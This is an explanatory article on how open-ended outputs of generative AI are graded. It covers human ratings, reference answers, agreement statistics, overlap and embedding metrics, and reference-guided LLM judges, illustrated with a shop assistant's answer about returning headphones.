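# Human ratings and reference answers in the evaluation of generative AI

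## What do ratings, written reasons and reference answers record?

People who build or buy generative AI systems need a way to judge the answers, summaries, translations and computer programs that these systems write. A multiple-choice test is easy to mark because it has an answer key, but most of what people ask of these systems has no such key. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers, which differ in wording and sometimes in substance. Examples include summarising a report and answering most of the questions customers ask a shop.

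Evaluators judge an open-ended answer mainly by asking a person to rate it, often with a sentence or two of explanation, or by comparing it with a reference answer. A reference answer is a correct or desired output that someone wrote for that input before any system's output was graded. In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call human evaluation the gold standard for quality, but say it is expensive and hard for others to reproduce. Reference answers are common in translation and summarisation, but according to the survey, one reference or a handful covers very few of the good answers to an open-ended request.

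### One question and three outputs

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI assistant, "Can I return opened headphones after 40 days?" The shop's reference answer is "Opened headphones cannot be returned after 30 days." Three versions of the assistant give the replies below, and a rater who has never seen the shop's policy scores each one from 1 to 5.

| Output | Rating | Written reason | Comparison with the reference |
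|---|---|---|---|
| "No. Once you have opened them the limit is 30 days, so day 40 is too late." | 4 | "Clear, answers the question." | Same answer |
| "Great news! You have 60 days to return opened headphones, so there is still plenty of time. Just bring your receipt." | 5 | "Friendly, and tells me what to do next." | Contradiction |
| "No. It's 30 days. Try reading the policy before you buy." | 2 | "Rude." | Same answer |

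A human rating is a person's judgement of one output. In this example, each rating combines everything the rater noticed but leaves out whether the reply was right about returns, which the rater could not check. The polished reply that contradicts the reference therefore gets the highest rating. Comparing the replies with the reference exposes the contradiction, but it cannot separate the correct paraphrase from the rude reply because the reference contains only a fact about returns. A shop that used only these ratings to choose replies would promise refunds it does not owe, and using only the reference might well lead it to send customers rude replies.

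A written reason, also called a rationale, is free text in which a rater explains a rating. The reason "Friendly, and tells me what to do next" gives no sign that the rater checked the policy, which is useful to know. An employee with the policy open would probably give the same reply a 1 and write "wrong, the limit is 30 days". The rude reply's 2 is ambiguous by itself because it could mean half wrong or unpleasant, and even a one-word reason would show which. Some rating schemes also have the rater mark the faulty words in the reply.

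### Forms of rating and forms of reference

Raters give scores on a scale, pass or fail verdicts, or preferences between two outputs. A scale records degree, but one person's 4 may be another person's 5. A pass or fail verdict avoids that problem but depends on the question. The rude reply passes if raters are asked "Is this correct?" but fails if they are asked "Would you send this?" Lan and colleagues consider comparing two outputs more robust and objective than scoring one alone. But a preference is only relative. If the shop pairs the polished contradiction with another wrong reply, one of them still wins, and the result doesn't show that neither is fit to send.

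Reference answers come in several forms too. The code samples in *Label during development*, a guide from Databricks, the company that created the MLflow testing software, include a single expected response, a list of acceptable phrasings and a list of key facts. For the headphones, the key facts might be that the limit is 30 days and that 40 days is past it. A grader who works from a list of facts can ignore wording and give partial credit.

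A list of references is ambiguous unless its writer states whether an answer needs just one of the items or all of them. The guide stores three phrasings of "Paris is the capital of France" under the name "expected_facts", as alternatives. MLflow's *Evaluation Datasets SDK Reference* uses the same name for facts that should appear in the response, which seems to require all of them. The difference hardly matters with three paraphrases of one fact. But if a shop accepts either an exchange or store credit as the right answer, a grader who requires every item in the list will fail a reply that correctly offers one.

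In Lan and colleagues' general scheme, an evaluation method takes a model's output, optionally with the context, the criteria and a reference, and returns a score or a preference, optionally with a written reason. Automatic metrics that need a reference are called reference-based, and those that use only the model's input and output are called reference-free.

### What each label belongs to

A rating applies only to the output that was rated. If the shop updates its assistant and the wording changes, the 4, the 5 and the 2 describe replies that no customer will see again, and somebody has to rate the new ones. A reference is written for the input, so the shop can use the same one to check any model's reply to the headphones question until its policy changes. With 200 test questions and ten versions of the assistant, the shop has 2,000 outputs to rate but only 200 references to write. The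 total expense also depends on what each label costs.

MLflow, an open-source platform for building and testing AI applications, makes the same distinction. In its documentation, *Expectation Concepts* separates "feedback", which evaluates how well the AI performed, from "expectations", which define what it should produce. Developers apply feedback after the system has generated an output, and set expectations before or during development. A feedback entry has a name, a value and a rationale, but the format doesn't require the value to match the rationale. One example in MLflow's *Feedback Concepts* gives a factual accuracy of 0.85, with the rationale that the response got the founding year wrong and three of four key facts right, which would be 0.75. The rationale field can also be filled in without giving a reason. In the Databricks guide, the rationale beside a human score of 4 is "Human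 evaluator rating".

Developers can reuse expectations by storing them in a test dataset. MLflow's *Evaluation Dataset Concepts* explains that the software identifies each record by a hash, a short code computed from the inputs. If a developer adds the headphones question again with an extra required fact, MLflow merges the fact into the existing record. The inputs must match exactly, and they include settings as well as the question, so the same question at two sampling temperatures makes two records.

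MLflow's two categories, feedback and expectations, are a little wider than "human rating" and "reference answer". Feedback can come from people, code or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another system's output. A judge that is also given a reference answer is called a reference-guided judge. Expectations can describe behaviour as well as answers. An example in MLflow's *Ground Truth Expectations* specifies a tone, a maximum length and whether the assistant should pass the customer to a human. This is close to a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. A rubric for the headphones question might give two points for the 30-day limit and one for courtesy, which would give all three replies different scores.

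The documentation also states that expectations are "always created by human experts". That is an assumption about how people use the software, which does not enforce it. Databricks' *Synthesize evaluation sets* describes a function that automatically generates questions and expected facts from a company's documents and returns the facts as expectations. When a developer adds a record with expectations and names no source, MLflow infers that the source is human. In the source code for single labels, the source type also defaults to "HUMAN". The label "HUMAN" beside a reference answer therefore gives little information about who wrote it, and none about whether that person knew the returns policy.

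The function that logs an expectation, the "correct" answer, attaches it to a trace, the record of one run of the application, so the person writing the expectation may already be able to see the system's answer. An organization that wants reference answers written independently of its system's output has to arrange that itself.

### Agreement beyond chance

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose five raters who don't know the policy all give a 5 to the polished reply that contradicts it. Their ratings are reliable because they agree, and they may be a valid measure of how pleasant the reply sounds, but they are not a valid measure of its accuracy.

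Evaluators can compute reliability from the ratings alone, which is one reason they report it so often. Counting matches is not quite enough. Let two employees mark the same 100 replies pass or fail, and let each of them pass 90. They both pass 82, both fail 2 and split on the other 16, so they agree on 84 replies. But two people who each passed 90 replies at random would both pass about 81 of them and both fail about 1, which already makes 82 matches. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for two raters, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

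$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If each employee passes 50 replies in a different set, chance agreement is only 0.50, and the same number of matches, 84, gives a kappa of 0.68.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead and defines alpha as $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For the two sets of replies above, alpha is 0.12 and 0.68, nearly the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage that it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and disagreements of different sizes, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts for much less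 than a 1 against a 5. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

Both coefficients can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. In *TenetBench*, a benchmark built on professional codes of ethics, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) cite another benchmark with 93.8% raw agreement and a kappa of exactly zero. They prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided. On one of their own labels, which almost never applied, AC1 was 0.980 and kappa was 0.545. For the shop's lopsided set, estimated chance agreement is 0.18 under AC1 and 0.82 under kappa, and AC1 is 0.80.

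So the same 100 pairs of verdicts yield 0.11 or 0.80. The low figure reflects real disagreement about which replies were bad. At least one of the employees failed 18 replies, but both failed only 2 of those. The 0.80 is a fair summary if the shop wants to know how often a second employee would return the same verdict, but 0.11 is more relevant if it is looking for bad replies. A coefficient is hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the count of each label.

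### Agreement on the wrong thing

Even a well-chosen agreement coefficient cannot establish that labels are valid. Anichkov and colleagues found that an LLM judge and a panel of specialists mostly assigned the same labels, but they note that this agreement does not show that either is right.

For the summarisation benchmark *SummEval* (Fabbri and colleagues, 2020), a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Agreement was slightly higher among the crowdworkers (alpha 0.49) than among the experts in their first round (0.41), so choosing a panel by first-round agreement would have favoured the crowdworkers. The experts reached 0.71 only in a second round, in which they could see one another's scores.

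Averaging then makes both panels look reliable. If one rater's scores have reliability $R$, the average of $k$ such raters has reliability $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$, so five crowdworkers at about 0.49 each give an average with a reliability of about 0.83. Yet Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that the two panels' averages correlate at only 0.006 to 0.072. The crowd's ratings varied with the source article but not detectably with which of the sixteen systems had written the summary. The crowdworkers were apparently responding consistently to something that all the summaries of one article share, which is no use in a benchmark meant to rank systems.

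Narayanan cautions that the expert and crowd panels followed different procedures as well as having different members, that the cause of their disagreement is unknown, and that the data don't show that the experts are right. But the panels are not interchangeable, since the same LLM judge has an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Saying that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies which humans.

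Language models can share a mistake in the same way. In *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali comments about migration, three models had to assign a persona to every comment. They agreed with one another but scored only 0.49 to 0.51 against human references on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A held-out human annotator scored 0.75. The models scored 0.75 to 0.86 once they could decline to choose a persona, so much of the shared error came from requiring them to choose. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions. All eight model answers agreed on 59% of the MedQA test set, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 13.4% of those questions. On a much harder set, the unanimous answer was wrong 79% of the time.

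Some kinds of consistency are better evidence of validity than others. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested models that scored people on a series of symptoms. Their scores were highly consistent across symptoms, but this consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well the scores identified people who reported depression. A model can score every symptom from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. Agreement between scores from differently worded versions of the prompt correlated with validity at 0.71, though it was more useful for flagging fragile set-ups than for finding one that beat a sensible default.

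Evidence of validity has to come partly from outside the ratings. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow the social sciences' approach to abstract and contested concepts, which have no directly observable, universally accepted labels. They separate the debate over what a concept should mean from the debate over whether an instrument measures it. In the shop's case, managers and customers can debate whether courtesy is part of a "good answer" without knowing any statistics. Whether a 1-to-5 score from strangers captures that meaning is a separate question about the instrument, for which Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. Content validity, for instance, concerns whether a measure covers everything that matters, and the headphones reference falls short if courtesy counts. Predictive validity concerns whether a measure forecasts something else of interest,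 such as how many customers arrive at the returns desk on day 40 expecting a refund.

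## How is an open-ended answer compared with a reference?

Methods for comparing an answer with a reference differ mainly in how much of the meaning they capture. The oldest compare spelling, and the newest use a language model to compare the two texts. Two more replies to the customer who wants to return opened headphones after 40 days show why the difference matters. The shop's reference is still "Opened headphones cannot be returned after 30 days."

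One new reply, "Opened headphones can be returned after 30 days," is wrong but shares seven of its eight words with the reference. The correct reply, "No, the return window has closed," shares none, because a program that compares spellings treats "return" and "returned" as different words.

### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match awards a point only if the answer and the reference are the same string, usually after a program has converted both to lowercase and removed punctuation. A correct answer worded differently from the reference gets zero, so the method suits questions with one accepted form of answer, such as a year or a product code. In mathematics, a looser version checks whether two expressions are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5.

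BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced for machine translation in 2002, gives partial credit. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

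Here $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get high precision by writing very little.

The wrong reply matches the reference on 7 of its 8 single words, 5 of its 7 pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 2 of its 5 four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/8, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.59. The right reply scores 0. The shop could raise the right reply's score by writing more references, but this would not lower the wrong reply's score, because BLEU credits an n-gram that occurs in any reference.

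ROUGE, a family of metrics for summarisation, mostly turns the question around and measures how much of the reference the answer covers:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{n-grams in the reference that also occur in the answer}}{\text{all n-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 is 0.88 for the wrong reply and 0 for the right one. ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gives the same result. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words. The right reply scores slightly above 0 on chrF because "return" is part of "returned", but its score is still far lower than the wrong reply's.

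On real questions too, ROUGE-L can rank two models in the opposite order from a judge that reads the reference answers. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and compared the answers with the agency's official replies. When the models were given the relevant law, Qwen3-8B had a ROUGE-L score of 39 and GPT-4o had 26. But a judge that read the official replies accepted 18% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 59% of GPT-4o's. The judge was GPT-4o itself, but bias towards its own answers seems unlikely to explain so large a gap, since two members of the team also graded those answers and found the judge too harsh on them.

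### Embedding similarity

BERTScore replaces spelling with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a word in its context, and words with similar uses get similar lists. For every word $a_i$ in the answer, the program finds the most similar word $r_j$ in the reference, and averages these similarities to get a precision. It then does the same starting from the reference to get a recall:

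$$P = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(a_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|R_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\cos(a_i, r_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The right reply now scores better, because "return" is close to "returned", but the wrong reply would almost certainly still get the higher score. Seven of its words also appear in the reference, in nearly the same context, and "can" has the same position in the sentence as "cannot". Embeddings represent what a sentence is about much better than whether it affirms or denies it.

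On the fire-safety questions, BERTScore ranked GPT-4o first, but it ranked a model with 1.5 billion parameters second, ahead of Exaone3.5-7.8B, even though the judge accepted 27% of the small model's answers and 47% of Exaone's. All five models scored between 60 and 66 on BERTScore, while the share of their answers that the judge accepted ranged from 14% to 59%.

### Metrics trained on human ratings

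Translation researchers have many human ratings because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects them for its competitions. COMET and MetricX are models trained to predict those ratings. COMET computes a score from embeddings of the source passage, the translation and the reference.

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google built a recent version of MetricX. They started from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, and changed it to output a number instead of text. The input contains the source, the translation and, if available, a reference. They first trained the model on scores from 0 to 100 given by mostly non-expert raters between 2015 and 2023. They then added ratings from professional translators, who mark each error and usually count 1 point for a minor one and 5 for a major one. They also added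 artificial examples of failures that are rare in the WMT data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source.

Trained metrics such as COMET learn from human ratings, so their scores reflect those ratings even when the input includes a reference. If such a metric agrees with a new panel of raters, that is good evidence that it can predict similar raters' judgments. It is weaker evidence that either the metric or the panel is right, because if the new panel and the earlier raters overlook the same kind of error, the metric's scores won't reflect it either. Pairing a panel with COMET therefore doesn't give an evaluator two independent signals.

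Suppose the shop's reference answer about the headphones is the English translation of a German returns policy. The wrong reply omits a "not", which a professional translator would mark as a major error, so a metric trained on such marks might catch it. As a translation, "No, the return window has closed" would also deserve a low score, because it omits the headphones and the 30 days. But it adequately answers the customer's question, so a low score would be wrong here. This is a good reason not to use a metric trained for a different task.

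The 2025 WMT competition complicated the view, held by many researchers, that word overlap was obsolete for evaluating translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared dozens of automatic evaluators with human ratings in 14 language pairs that had reference translations. They measured how often an evaluator ordered two translations of the same passage as the human rater did, with an allowance for ties, and how well it reproduced the human ranking of whole translation systems.

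| Evaluator | Input besides the translation | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (embeddings, like BERTScore) | Reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | Reference | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Source | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Sentinel-cand (a deliberately handicapped control) | Nothing | 0.494 | 0.572 |

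The old metrics did best on single passages, and LLM judges did best at ranking systems. Lavie and colleagues call the first result surprising and don't claim to have explained it, but they note that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years and the languages more varied. None of the methods graded single passages precisely. Even the control in the last row, which looks only at the translation and not at the source or the reference, came within 0.07 of the best method on them.

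These are 2025 results, and the field moves quickly. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, given no reference, now rank systems better than traditional neural metrics do.

### The reference-guided judge

A reference-guided judge can take account of a "not", and it can also work out that day 40 is past a 30-day limit. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, lay out the basic procedure. The models they tested are now old, so their accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but the steps have hardly changed:

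1. The evaluator gives a question to the system under test and records its answer.
2. A program puts the question, the answer and the reference into one prompt. The prompt assigns the role of an impartial judge and requests "True" or "False" with a short explanation.
3. The judge returns its verdict. Badshah and Sajjad ran three different judge models and took the majority vote.

Most of the difficulty lies in the grading rule given in the judge's prompt. Two common rules differ on a seemingly minor point. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) uses the first, which requires the answer to contain at least as much information as the reference. The answer may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", and a number may be off by up to 1%. The judge checks only whether the two match, not whether the answer is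 true.

OpenAI wrote the other rule for SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard prompt for grading question answering. It grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer needs only the part of the reference that the question asks for. Hedging is fine as long as the answer includes all of that part and nothing that contradicts the reference. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

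A third option is to split the reference into its key facts and check the answer against each one. Here the facts are that the limit is 30 days and that day 40 is past it. The judge decides whether the answer states, omits or contradicts each fact, and the score is the share of facts stated.

This is what each rule implies for the two replies, if the judge applies it to the letter:

| Grading rule | "Opened headphones can be returned after 30 days." | "No, the return window has closed." |
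|---|---|---|
| The answer must cover everything in the reference | No match | No match, because the 30 days are missing |
| The answer must cover what the question asks for | Incorrect | Correct |
| Each fact counts separately | 0 of 2, with both contradicted | 1 of 2, with one omitted |

All three rules detect the contradiction, which none of the overlap metrics could do. The rules give different verdicts on the correct reply, which omits the number of days. That reply is incomplete if the shop wants customers to hear the number, but fine if they only need a yes or no.

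Checking facts can also go wrong in two ways. A careless judge might credit the wrong reply for mentioning "30 days", which would tie it with the right one at 1 of 2. The judge therefore needs "contradicted" as a possible verdict, and perhaps that verdict should fail the whole answer. The list also covers only what the reference contains, so a reply that states both facts and then adds "but we can always make an exception, so bring them in" gets full marks unless the judge also looks for false additions.

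### Answer matching and its agreement with people

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple-choice tests with "answer matching", their name for reference-guided grading of free answers to questions with a short reference. The evaluator removes the options from a multiple-choice question, lets the system answer in its own words, and has a judge compare the answer with the option the test's creators marked as correct.

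The argument for using a reference is that it makes the judge's job easier. Let $\mathcal{A}_Q$ be the set of all correct answers to question $Q$. Without a reference, the judge must decide whether the response $R$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}_Q$, which can take as much knowledge as answering the question. With a reference $a$, the judge only has to decide whether $R$ and $a$ are equivalent in the context of $Q$, which often requires only recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit.

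Comparing an answer with a reference is sometimes harder than checking the answer directly. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, for example, it is easy to check a drawing for a loop. Working out whether the drawing shows the same network as the reference can be much harder, and it is unnecessary because a different network with a loop is just as good.

The first test of the method used mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can establish which answers are right. Agreement with the program was measured by Scott's $\pi$, a chance-corrected coefficient closely related to Cohen's kappa. A judge with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98. Multiple-choice grading of the same evaluated system on the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because that system picked the right option on problems it could not solve without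 seeing the options.

Natural-language answers needed human graders, so two members of Chandak and colleagues' team graded about 800 responses on each of two tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers university subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. They compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. The team reports that recent models' grades reach "near-perfect" agreement with the human grades, within the range of agreement between the two people. Even Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, came close.

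This is strong evidence that a cheap model can compare two short texts about as well as a person can. It does not show that the verdicts are correct, because the human graders used the same references.

The result also comes from questions that are fairly easy to grade. The team kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without the options and had a single correct answer, apart from paraphrases. For MMLU-Pro, a language model first cut 12,000 questions to about 5,500, and the two graders then kept 493 from a sample of 800. This filtering removed many of the questions in law, psychology and history. Chandak and colleagues say that their findings do not apply to questions with several correct answers, and that matching is poorly suited to translation, summarisation and programming. They also did not test answers designed to exploit the judge, such as a reply that the limit is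 "14, 30 or possibly 60 days".

### Judges that override the reference

A judge can be given a reference answer and still grade by what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to either a plausible alternative, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated name from the same dataset. They wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference it was given, even if that reference is wrong.

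Many of the thirteen judges did not follow the reference when it was replaced with a different answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of cases correctly with the original references and 49.8% with unrelated replacements. The second score is near chance because GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, accepting only 14% of those that matched the replacement. It did better with plausible replacements, grading 77.1% of cases correctly. Plausible replacements are probably closer to the conflicts that occur in practice, where a reference is out of date or reflects a local rule.

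Several results point to stored knowledge as the cause:

- When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.
- Judges did worse when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.
- They did worse on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

Instructions helped only somewhat. With unrelated replacements, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped when the replacement was plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them the judge had appealed to its own knowledge.

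They conclude that the weakness persists as models get larger. Their results allow a more hopeful reading, because although size alone did not help, newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5, from August 2025, lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. On SciQ, when the replacements were unrelated, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points and the ordinary version lost 49.3. But evaluators often choose small judges to save money, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B still lost 40 points.

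A judge that overrides a wrong reference will sometimes reach the correct verdict, but the score then mixes two standards, the reference and what the judge has already learned, with no record of which one decided a given case. The risk is probably modest for the headphones, since a judge is unlikely to have learned much about one shop's returns policy. The shop can test this by changing "30 days" to "50 days" in a few references and checking whether the verdicts change too.

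### Judges that are too strict

A judge can also follow the reference too closely. For the fire-safety questions, Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o a very short prompt that instructed it to return 1 if the answer was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the official reply, and 0 otherwise. Two members of the team then independently graded GPT-4o's answers with the official reply and the relevant law at hand. They agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.88).

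| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the people on 88.3% of the answers, a kappa of about 0.74. Nearly all of its errors were failing answers that people considered correct. It did this for 10.8% of all answers, or 15% of those that people considered correct. The system's accuracy would therefore be 62% by the judge's ratings, compared with 72% by the people's.

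Chae and colleagues found that some of the wrongly failed answers were accurate but less specific than the official reply. More often, the official reply was brief, and the judge treated correct details added by the system as departures from the reference. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it combines accuracy and completeness in a single-digit score and, unlike the prompt for answer matching, does not include a statement that extra information is allowed. The few answers that the judge wrongly passed were mostly generic and left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

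Because the errors are so one-sided, people who reread only the answers that this judge failed, 38% of the total, would find 92% of its mistakes.

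## When does a reference answer improve grading?

A reference answer can settle the headphones question because the shop has a single returns policy. Suppose the shop also asks its assistant to write a product description for the headphones, and an employee first writes a reference description that highlights the carrying case. Many other descriptions would be just as good, such as one that highlights the battery instead.

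Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, conclude that a reference helps a judge when it gives the only acceptable answer, but does harm when it is one of many acceptable outputs. The evidence that it helps in the first case is strong. Some experiments also find harm in the second case, though how much seems to depend on what the evaluator tells the judge to do with the reference.

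### Questions with one right answer

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions about business and finance, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, with a worked answer to each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test, after correcting its reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 responses "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

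Five of the models then acted as judges of the same responses. Each judge worked with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the human-written one. These are the results for GPT-4o, as Cohen's kappa with the human graders, from the April 2026 revision of the paper:

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
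| Those GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Those GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the human reference helped somewhat. On questions it could not answer, its grades were little better than chance until it had the human reference. Its own reference did not help there, presumably because it repeated the mistake. Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses, so the 0.81 on these harder questions doesn't mean that GPT-4o grades them better than easy ones. F1, another accuracy measure, is nearly equal for the two groups (0.84 and 0.86).

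A good reference can also help more than a stronger judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, reached 0.63 with the human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them.

The references seem to help mainly because they are correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after people had verified them, and 0.69 with the human-written answers. A reference from an unrelated question gave 0.50, about the same as having no reference. An organisation could have a model draft its references and pay experts only to check them, with a modest loss in agreement.

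### Agreement from a shared answer key

One problem with this evidence is that the human graders also saw the references. Krumdick and colleagues told them to grade "only with respect to the reference answer" and to treat it as correct even if they found an error in it. The judge's prompt also describes the reference as always correct. Giving the judge and the graders the same reference will make them agree more, even if the reference is wrong. The rise from 0.47 to 0.68 therefore combines the effect of giving the judge the right answer with the effect of giving it the answer the graders were using.

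*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides a test without this problem. It uses JudgeBench, a set of response pairs built from existing datasets, with one right and one wrong response in each pair. GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference for each question without seeing which response was right. The judges were 14 "decision models", cheap models that return probabilities for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions without writing any text. They picked the right response in 67% to 85% of pairs without a reference and 82% to 93% with one, and every model improved.

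A shared key cannot explain that gain. Part of it may come from a change in the task, because the judge compared two responses when it had no reference but checked each response separately when it had one. But the best score, 93.4%, is almost the same as the 93.1% that GPT-5.6 achieved when it judged the pairs itself with reasoning turned on. The cheap judges apparently relied on the ability of the model that wrote the references. If so, they can't do much better than that model.

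Using tasks with computable answers also avoids the problem. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to 755 numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, neither of two small open models (8 and 14 billion parameters) could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even with the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 17% of the wrong answers and rejected 7% of the correct ones. Because only 20.4% of the answers were correct, the wrongly accepted answers far outnumbered the wrongly rejected ones, and Qwen3-8B overestimated the systems' accuracy at 32.5%.

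A reference can help even if nobody has written one in advance, as long as the correct answer can be worked out from the available material. When an AI agent uses another program, for instance to book a flight, it has to fill in values such as the date. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested a method that works out the correct value from the full history of the task and gives it to the judge as a reference. This improved every judge on every benchmark. Neither giving the judge more context nor having it reason more achieved the same gain on its own.

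### Grading without the answer

These results make sense if a judge without a reference has to solve the question itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns this idea into a simple model for tasks with a single answer. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge would answer correctly, and let $k$ be the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a response if it matches the judge's own answer, and when the judge is mistaken, it is equally likely to land on any of the $k-1$ wrong answers. It follows that

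$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{correct}) = c, \qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}.$$

With four possible answers and $c = 0.6$, the judge accepts 60% of correct responses and 13% of wrong ones. If the judge follows a correct reference, the effect is the same as raising $c$ to 1.

When grading free text, judges often err by being too lenient. The model implies the opposite, because $k$ is effectively infinite for free text, so the judge would never accept a wrong response and would err only by being too strict. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) found, in tests covering three languages, that judges without a reference tended to credit incorrect answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and in the sample that people had also graded, the changes generally brought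 the judges closer to the human verdicts.

Judges are similarly generous when they score on a scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look good in isolation.

So judges don't always re-solve the question, and sometimes they probably just check whether the response reads well. When they do re-solve it, language models often reach the same wrong answer, as the unanimous errors on medical exam questions showed.

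Kumar and colleagues found one case that looks more like re-solving. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked short answers from HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers. It flagged 20% of the correct answers as errors when given only the answer, and 54% when also given the question. They attribute the increase to the question prompting the judge to generate its own answer and use it as a reference. This is only a plausible guess, because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

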